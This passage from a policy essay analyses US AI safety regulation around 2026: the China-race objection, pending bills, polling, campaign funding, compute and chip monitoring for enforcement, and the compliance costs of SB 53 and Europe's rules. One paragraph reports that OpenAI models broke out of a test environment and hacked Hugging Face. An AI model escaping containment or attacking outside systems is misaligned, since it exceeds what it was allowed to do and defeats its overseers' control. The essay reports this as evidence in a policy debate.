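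Trump was also about to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The summit made progress on other matters, but afterwards Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This makes the China objection harder to take at face value, because if the trouble with a slowdown is that China won't join, an American president has a strong reason to find out whether it would.

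He sounded milder by early November, when Reuters reported that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The first remark leaves room for a rule that causes little delay, as the China objection should. The second seems to exclude any binding rule, however little delay it causes.

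### The bills in Congress

Several AI safety bills are before Congress, most with sponsors from both parties. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Hawley and Blumenthal have moved from the 2023 licensing outline to a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

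A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would give the government more direct power than the other bills here, so the control objection applies to it much more. A careful critic would ask who could give the order, on what evidence, and how quickly a judge could review it.

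In September Thune was still working with Klobuchar on an unpublished bill, with help from Cruz, and wasn't sure it would gain support. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, didn't expect a vote, citing limited time and other priorities. According to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

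Supporters of these bills disagree about pre-emption for reasons unrelated to China. Many safety advocates dislike the Obernolte–Trahan bill because it would suspend state laws, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding the states with a weak federal standard. In 2025, Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the ten-year ban. He rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

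### Whether the words fit the rule

Politicians and lobbyists have used much the same words to raise the China objection against mild rules as against severe ones. If the objection were an estimate of lost time, people would press it harder against severe rules.

| Proposal | What it asked for | China objection | Control objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and a duty to hold back very dangerous models | A minor theme | Mostly about open-weight models | Vetoed |
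| SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2025 | Mainly disclosure | State rules help China to win | Little used | Enacted, RAISE after weakening |
| Federal testing order, 2026 | Voluntary review | It would get in the way of the American lead | It could turn into licensing | Signed after a 12-day delay |
| Pacing, September 2026 | A coordinated slowdown | It would give up the American edge | Companies want a cartel | No binding rule |
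| UN oversight, September 2026 | International safeguards | Whoever wins AI wins | A "globalist scheme" | Rejected by Trump |

The totalitarianism objection has varied with the strictness of the proposal more than the China objection has. Sacks worried about a new bureaucracy when the proposal was a federal review, and Trump spoke of globalists when it was international. Hardly anyone with power over SB 53 claimed that publishing a safety plan would lead to tyranny.

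Companies and politicians have also cited competition with China to oppose rules that have nothing to do with catastrophes. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work, the race was "effectively over". Trump said in July 2025 that developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from, and that China wasn't doing it. His order on state laws, which describes a race with adversaries, singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms. Child safety is the main exception. The order asked for a federal law that would override state AI laws, but told officials not to propose overriding those that protect children.

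The objection may still be right about some rules. A copyright rule, for example, could slow American developers more than SB 53 does by taking away their training data. But someone who uses the same sentence against requirements to pay authors, prevent bias in hiring and report dangerous incidents has not worked out how much each would slow developers. Politicians likewise exempted the duty to protect children from chatbots because voters care about it, although it also takes engineers' time and nobody showed that it would slow developers less.

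The China objection has worked best when it had to persuade only one person. It probably helped to delay the testing order, though a president who dislikes regulation might have balked without it. It also gave Trump a public reason to reject pacing. It failed in the Senate in 2025 and did not stop governors in California, New York or Illinois. Sponsors may also have held back bills because they expected the objection, and a record of actual proposals would not include those.

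### What voters choose when a poll mentions the trade-off

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI in exchange for safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China, surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. But a large majority also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

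Those answers are compatible if people think the country can tolerate some delay. The question about rules mentioned slower development, but it didn't specify which rules or how much slower, or mention China overtaking the United States as a result. One respondent may have had in mind a safety report that takes a week to write, and another a licence that takes a year to get. The 80% is therefore good evidence against the claim that voters want speed above everything, but weak evidence that they support any particular law.

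In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, polled about 1,000 Americans about the race to build powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question said the careful approach would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who feared China could choose it on security grounds. In another question from the same poll, 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China. Half preferred that the United States use its lead to stop any country from building a dangerously powerful system, through safety restrictions and tough testing.

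A pollster on the other side could just as easily create the opposite impression by asking whether the United States should "fall behind China because of regulation". That wording presupposes that regulation would make the United States lose its lead, so people who doubt this have no way to say so. A fairer question would name a rule, estimate the delay it would cause and the size of the present lead, and state the danger the rule is meant to reduce. The phrasing has so much influence because few people know enough about AI to supply those figures themselves.

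Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of such messages in an experiment for "Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends" (2019). They randomly assigned people to read either nothing or a short text about competition with China that was nationalist, explained the risks of an arms race, or stressed humanity's common interests. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should cooperate with China even at the expense of some advantages. People who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed more with cooperating than with investing. Agreement with one statement barely predicted agreement with the other, so many people saw no contradiction between competing and cooperating. The survey dates from 2018, before the public had used chatbots, and it measured answers given minutes after reading, so it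 can't show how people respond to years of argument from both sides.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen's venture capital firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale and others. It wants a single national framework rather than what it calls a patchwork of state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million in February 2026. Companies that publicly disagree about safety rules are therefore funding opposing sides, and each has a commercial interest in the result.

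Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It warned about China when it announced the campaign against him, but the advertisements it paid for attacked his former job at Palantir and that company's work for immigration enforcement, a sensitive subject for Democratic voters in New York. Lonsdale, one of the fund's backers, co-founded Palantir. The fund's strategists evidently thought immigration would sway those voters more than the race with China. Whoever wins, the result of an election fought on such advertisements is weak evidence of what voters think of safety rules.

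## Whether enforcing AI rules requires mass surveillance or world government

Enforcing a safety rule requires finding out who is breaking it and being able to stop them. The number of people this affects varies enormously between rules.

| Rule | Who would be watched | Who would watch | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A handful of large developers | A state office and the Attorney General | Fines |
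| Outside audits | The same developers | Private auditors | Reporting what they find |
| Pacing | The same developers' use of compute | Auditors with access to company records | Depends on the law or agreement |
| Licensing | Anyone planning a large training run | A national regulator | Refusing permission |
| Chip tracking | Owners of data-centre chips | Chipmakers and export officials | Penalties and an end to further sales |
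| Lasting worldwide halt | Owners of even small clusters, and some researchers | An international body and national police | Prosecution, and pressure or force against states |

### Watching a few companies

The title of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes California's approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and Illinois laws with California's. California officials work mainly from documents that developers send them, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

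So far officials have learned too little under this system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody was hurt, and most of the law's categories of reportable incidents require serious harm. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this incident as one of his two reasons for asking the industry to slow down.

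California may now go much further. On 18 November the state published recommendations, which Newsom's office summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. These proposals would not involve watching the public, but they would turn a power to fine developers into a power to stop them, so someone who fears state control of companies has good reason to look at them closely.

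Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, with ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this on its own, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

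An assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, shows how limited this kind of oversight can be. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers could not check most of the reasoning. A law could fix this by requiring the full report to be sent to an official who must keep it secret. That would strengthen the oversight and also give the government more knowledge of a company's plans.

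A pacing rule would need more detailed records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all the compute it uses and the purpose of each job. In their example, the share of compute used to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They don't think basic logs would be enough, because companies would have a strong incentive to disguise research as something else. They estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

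Their sample log also has a field for the user who ran each job, which contains staff names and what look like account keys. A system built to monitor companies could therefore also collect information about their customers. Auditors measuring how much compute went to research have little need for customers' identities, so a pacing law could require companies to remove them from the logs.

Somebody would also have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include some harmless work than miss real capabilities research. They note that the simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but would leave no room for safety research. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which matters for civil liberties because the rules would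 not cover a researcher who is thinking, writing or running small experiments.

### Knowing where the chips are

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware in "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024). Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips and deny them to people, and very few companies can make the best ones. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, because anyone can copy them. The paper also warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommended exempting small-scale AI computing.

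A location check can be fairly simple. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the chip's location enough to show that one sold to Malaysia is probably not in China. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing.

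Measuring how someone uses a chip would be more intrusive than locating it, and a switch to disable it remotely would give far more power to whoever controlled the switch. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. But the company had rejected kill switches and hidden access in a blog post that August, saying they would be a gift to hackers. Critics can reasonably worry that once the location system existed, a later law would add the more intrusive functions.

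Most owners of these chips are companies, because a single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the United States has restricted sales of a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, to China since 2023, so a tracking law that copied the export-control list could cover some home computers unless legislators exempted them. Enforcement doesn't require a world government, because American companies design most of the chips and American export law already applies to them.

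### What a lasting halt would reach

The most detailed plans for a halt would cover much more than data centres. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. The coalition would monitor runs above 10^22 operations and any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute suggested a lower limit of eight advanced chips.

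Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars. Many universities and small companies have that many, but very few households do. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The limit is that low partly to stop anyone from hiding a large training run by splitting it among many small clusters.

The draft agreement would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, including some work on more efficient training. This prohibition is the part closest to what critics fear because, unlike a register of chips, it would require officials to judge what scientists may investigate and tell each other. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face a serious First Amendment challenge, for the reasons raised in Bernstein's encryption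 case.

Such a halt would need an international inspectorate, but member countries could keep their own parliaments, courts and armies. Enforcing it would be harder in countries that refused to join. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. A coalition that did this would not be a world government, though the country it attacked might see little difference.

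### How better algorithms bring in more people

The critics' strongest technical point is that the compute needed for any particular ability keeps falling, as researchers find better ways to train models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined results from many tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

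C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as training methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older estimate of three. The table applies both rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to finish the training in three months at the faster rate of improvement, again assuming 4 × 10^14 operations per second each.

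| | Operations, if efficiency triples each year | Operations, if it rises sixfold each year | H100s needed at the sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

Only a few organisations can assemble 32,000 chips, but many could rent 150. At $2 per chip per hour, the cost of the training run would fall from about $140 million to about $650,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips also improve by about 1.3 times a year in operations per dollar, and concludes that monitoring must either start with a large share of the world's compute or expand over time. At the sixfold rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now would need less than the draft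 agreement's limit of 10^24 in about two and a half years, which helps explain why its drafters also wanted to restrict research.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, because their estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with only four models in each. They also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned this kind of assumption in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), finding that some of the most important advances helped large models much more than small ones. If that pattern continues, the numbers in the lower rows of the table are too small. But Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, and copying a stronger model's abilities can take less compute than developing them independently.

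A halt might also slow the improvement itself, since developers test many of their ideas in large experiments. After training a model, an attacker may also need enough chips to run many copies of it. Somebody with 150 chips could not run the huge swarm of agents that Amodei fears, though one copy might be enough to give expert help with a biological weapon.

Critics gained new evidence on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated this figure. The next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another commenter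 inferred that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He correctly noted that Kaplan wrote about most models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods might cut this to a third, in which case matching it would still take 10^26.

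The consequence for existing law is clearer, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the 10^26 threshold. In California, a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but it must publish a safety report only when it releases a model that exceeds the threshold. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature anticipated that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

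Lowering the threshold would close the gap, but each reduction would bring more developers under the law. "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, instead proposes regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research. The law would then keep applying to a few rich companies no matter how efficient their training became, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

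OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A regulator also couldn't work out the loss from a data centre's electricity bill, so one who relied on it would need people inside the company rather than a wider register of chips.

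The critics are therefore right about a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands forever, because governments would have to watch more and more computers, restrict research, or both. A rule meant to gain a year or two has much less of this problem, because few organisations could catch up in that time. Society would have to use the delay to build the kind of defences Buterin favours.

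### Inspectors, bank examiners and cash reports

Nuclear inspection is the usual example of strict control without mass surveillance. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses inspectors, cameras and seals to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it does not need to watch ordinary people. It is not a world government either, as North Korea showed when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But inspectors could confine themselves to reactors and fuel plants for half a century only because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall sixfold a year.

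Nuclear secrecy has also restricted speech. In 1979 the American government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had relied on public information. Officials dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A ban on AI research could cause such disputes much more often, because far more people study AI than bomb design.

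The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AI rules in one respect, since its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants whose products have peaceful uses. National laws implementing it can also reach individuals. Federal prosecutors used the American law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The Supreme Court threw out her conviction in 2014, ruling that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a local crime. A badly drafted law implementing an AI treaty could produce similar cases, though Bond's also shows that a court can rein in prosecutors.

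Amodei himself makes a comparison with bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. American regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks and keep most of their findings confidential. This intensive oversight of a few firms hasn't led to state control of everyone's spending. But supervisors can abuse their influence. The National Rifle Association accused the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI regulator, of pressing banks and insurers to cut ties with the group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

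Critics have a better precedent in financial reporting. Rules that followed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The government has never raised that threshold, which was worth more than $75,000 in today's money when the rules began. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial firms filed about 20.8 million of these reports and another 4.6 million about activity they considered suspicious. Most people in the cash reports had done nothing wrong. Inflation extended a measure against organised crime to ordinary customers without a vote by legislators.

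As AI training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations misses more of the capable models, and California's legislature would have to vote to lower it. That vote is a safeguard that would be missing if an international body could lower its own threshold without a legislature's approval.

Controls on encryption in the 1990s also reached individuals. Federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program spread abroad over the internet, before dropping the case. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while two government agencies held copies of the keys. Few people bought it, a researcher found a serious flaw in 1994, and the government abandoned the plan. Officials had tried to control something that anyone could copy, so they had to pursue the people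 who copied it. A rule against possessing a downloaded AI model would resemble the encryption controls, because anyone can copy model weights once a developer has published them. A rule on large clusters resembles nuclear inspection instead, because chips can't be copied that way.

### Powers the government already had

The American government put heavy pressure on AI companies in 2026 without any federal safety law. Its dispute with Anthropic began over military contracts. The company would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no interest in either, but insisted on being free to use the model for every lawful purpose. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, which would treat the company as essential to national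 defence. His alternative was to name it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national defence.

Hegseth carried out the second. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic because they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism, and called the idea behind them "Orwellian". In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Roytburg reports that the administration also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. The ban on two Anthropic models in June and Trump's public warning to AI companies in September added to the pressure.

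These events support the fear of state control. Officials punished an American company for refusing to drop limits on surveillance, and a licensing office under the same president could have punished it more quietly by leaving its application unanswered. Anyone who proposes a federal power to block or shut down models has to assume that a hostile administration will use it.

But officials took all of these powers from procurement and export laws, not from an AI safety rule. Congress wrote those laws for other purposes, and they leave officials wide discretion. Judge Lin could act because the Constitution and the procurement law set limits, and she could check the officials' actions against them. A safety law could make that check easier. It could name the dangers that justify an order, require evidence and written reasons, provide a quick appeal to a judge, and make the order expire unless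 officials renew it.

A new law with good limits would not repeal the old powers. If Congress gave a regulator a narrow power to stop dangerous models and left existing powers in place, a president who could not meet the law's conditions could go back to export controls or the supply-chain label. The events of 2026 therefore support both the fear and the demand for legal limits, and those limits have to cover the powers the government already uses against AI companies as well as any that a safety law would add.

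## How much safety rules would slow American developers

The argument that safety rules would make America lose a race with China assumes that the rules would slow American developers down. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated what rules like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would cost a developer. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries than non-profits, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost OpenAI between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

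Alexander then asked people who work in AI laboratories whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, at 1% of training costs. He guessed that outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1%. On these figures, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best would instead train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, so the loss would be less than a week.

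### What the estimate assumes

The 1% figure depends heavily on the cost of training. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a training run at the law's threshold of 10^26 operations costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. Testing that costs $25 million would add almost a third to the cost of an $80 million run. Some frontier models may be that cheap to train, since Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations.

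Comparing the cost of a year of testing with that of a single training run is misleading, because a developer also pays for experiments, salaries and failed runs, and one testing team can work on several models. Revenue is a steadier basis for comparison. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. Spending $25 million on a year of testing would take 5% of that, a noticeable expense for a company just over the threshold. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it would take 0.125%.

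Alexander also assumes that the law makes developers do as much testing as METR and Apollo do. SB 53 doesn't specify how much testing developers must do. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework of its own design, so a developer could comply for much less. The largest developers were also running such tests before any law required them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework that the company had already adopted, and the law did not add costs that OpenAI would have paid anyway.

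Multiplying by ten is the weakest step, because Alexander bases it on conversations with people he doesn't name. They may well be right that delay matters more than the price of the tests. But he expresses the delay as a share of the training cost, and a company can't always make up a lost month by spending more. The 1% is a reasonable guess at what SB 53 costs the biggest developers in money, and may be too high, but it is not an estimate of the time they would lose.

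### Official and independent figures

A federal proposal gives a better idea of how much work safety rules would create for developers than the California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53, which deals with costs to the state, such as enforcing the whistleblower clause. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. Officials would then send questions about security, the ownership of model weights and the results of safety tests, and companies would have 30 days to answer. The department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, and that at most 15 companies would have to report, all of them well-resourced. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department finalized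 the rule.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided those 5,000 hours among 15 companies and got 333 each, or about two months of one person's work. But 15 was the department's maximum. If only five companies had to report, the same total would be 1,000 hours each. Industry associations told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. Rinehart, who also distrusts official estimates, prompted three AI models to act as a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These estimates are poor evidence of what companies would spend, but even the highest is only a little over half a year of one employee's time.

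The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the toughest version of Europe's AI Act then under negotiation would cost about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in each. That version required outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. Besides the outside evaluation and paperwork, the estimate included five extra staff per model on San Francisco salaries, who were assumed to be needed for three months for the smaller model and more than five months for the larger.

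The group favoured stricter rules, and its percentages make the cost of compliance look low. It put the investment in a model of 10^26 operations at €2 billion because it counted the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can use again. That is roughly 25 times the figure in *SB 53 FAQs* for the same amount of computing. Compliance costs of €1.4 million would be nearly 2% of the lower figure. That is still small, but the €1.4 million covers only salaries, tests and documents. If a company had to hold back a finished model for the five months that its evaluators needed, the delay would cost it far more than their pay.

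### Money, staff time and two kinds of delay

A safety rule can require a developer to spend money or staff time, delay a release, or slow development, and some of these do much more damage in a race than others. The largest developers can spare money most easily. Staff time is harder to replace, because few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of them would otherwise be improving it. Alexander mentions that Mark Zuckerberg offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion. A rule that takes a thousand hours of lawyers' time therefore does much less harm than one that takes a thousand hours from senior researchers.

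A required wait before release slows a developer less if it can train its next model in the meantime. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and a rule makes it wait 30 days before releasing each one. If it can train the next model while testers examine the last, it still releases one every three months, and after two years and eight models it is still only one month behind where it would have been. If the rule instead barred the company from starting the next model until the tests ended, each would take four months, and it would finish six models in two years instead of eight.

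Late releases can still slow development indirectly. The company may earn less from customers and so have less to spend on chips, and its engineers learn later how people use the model. Developers also use their best models to write code and run experiments, so a rule that barred internal use during the tests would also delay the next model. SB 53 requires developers to report on the risks of internal use, but they can keep using the model while officials read the reports.

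| Rule | Money and staff time | Delay to release | Delay to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, such as SB 53 | Small for the largest developers | None, if the report is ready on time | None required |
| Test before release | Moderate | Up to the length of the test | Little, unless the rule covers internal use |
| Licence before training | Moderate | Follows from the delay to training | As long as the regulator takes |
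| Pacing | Potentially large | Intended | Intended |

Penalties can also slow developers, because a company's lawyers may hold up a release they aren't sure complies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier and stricter California bill set fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. On $1 billion of compute, the first fine could have reached $100 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a large developer has much less reason to delay a release out of caution.

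### What Europe's privacy law did to companies

Critics of regulation can find firmer evidence than guesses about hours in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law, enforced since May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a late 2024 commentary warning that hasty AI laws could help China, says that complying with the GDPR reduced profits by 8%.

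That figure comes from a 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente, who studied companies in 61 countries. Their VoxEU summary, *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, reports that companies targeting European markets lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small information technology companies lost twice the average share of profits, while the largest technology companies had no statistically significant loss.

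Two of the same economists found a much smaller effect in the journal version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), which used data from 2011 to 2020 on about 277,000 firms outside the European Union. They calculated how much of each industry's output in each country went to European consumers, then compared firms in more and less exposed industries before and after 2018. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for shocks that hit a whole sector of one country in a given year.

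Across all these firms, the economists found no statistically significant effect on profits. Technology firms with greater exposure to Europe had 2.1% lower profits, but their sales didn't change, which suggests that the law hurt them by raising costs rather than by driving customers away. The fall in profits began in 2017, as companies prepared for the law, and was no longer statistically significant from 2019. The burden was heavier on small firms by two of the three measures of size. The economists do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the lower profits, since exposed firms may have differed in ways that the data didn't capture. Brookings repeated the 8% figure months after they had published the 2.1% estimate.

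A study of existing firms' profits leaves out the firms that nobody started. In a review of the wider research, Johnson (2024) concluded that the GDPR also reduced venture funding for technology firms, pushed companies out of the market faster and slowed the entry of new ones. The effect on start-ups is the most worrying result for AI, because a start-up that can't raise money will never become a frontier developer, and the loss would not show up for years.

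SB 53 probably wouldn't affect AI developers the way the GDPR has affected firms. The GDPR applies to firms of every size and restricts the use of personal data, which many of them sell or depend on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and the law doesn't take away their data, chips or any other input. Hiring a compliance officer is a serious expense for a ten-person firm but a trivial one for OpenAI. A 2.1% fall in profits also wouldn't necessarily delay a company's next product by 2.1%.

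The European evidence would be more relevant if legislators lowered the thresholds as training became cheaper, because the laws would then cover smaller companies. It would also be more relevant to a licensing system whose fixed costs discouraged newcomers from trying to build frontier models.

Supporters of regulation sometimes go further and argue that rules encourage innovation. Abiri cites a 2017 review of environmental rules by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that rules could lead companies to invent cleaner technology. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms patented more inventions related to the GDPR. But a patent on a better way to record consent doesn't mean a company is improving its main product any faster. A testing rule for AI would probably lead to better tests, which would be valuable but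 would not by themselves make the models more capable.

### Rules on companies that use AI

The most expensive AI rules tend to apply to the many organisations that use AI rather than the few that develop frontier models. Brookings says that complying with Europe's AI Act would cost €400,000 per company and reduce AI investment there by 20% over five years. These figures match a 2021 study by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, but in that study €400,000 was the cost to a small business of deploying one "high-risk" system.

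ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) describes a dispute over that study. Its author, Ben Mueller, had included the cost of setting up a quality management system. European Commission staff called this misleading, because most companies that make AI systems already had one. Mueller replied that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems the law would treat as high-risk.

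The European Union has since accepted that its timetable was too ambitious. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, which draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, had already reported that companies faced significant hurdles in applying the act. But high-risk systems are those used for tasks like screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, are much closer to SB 53.

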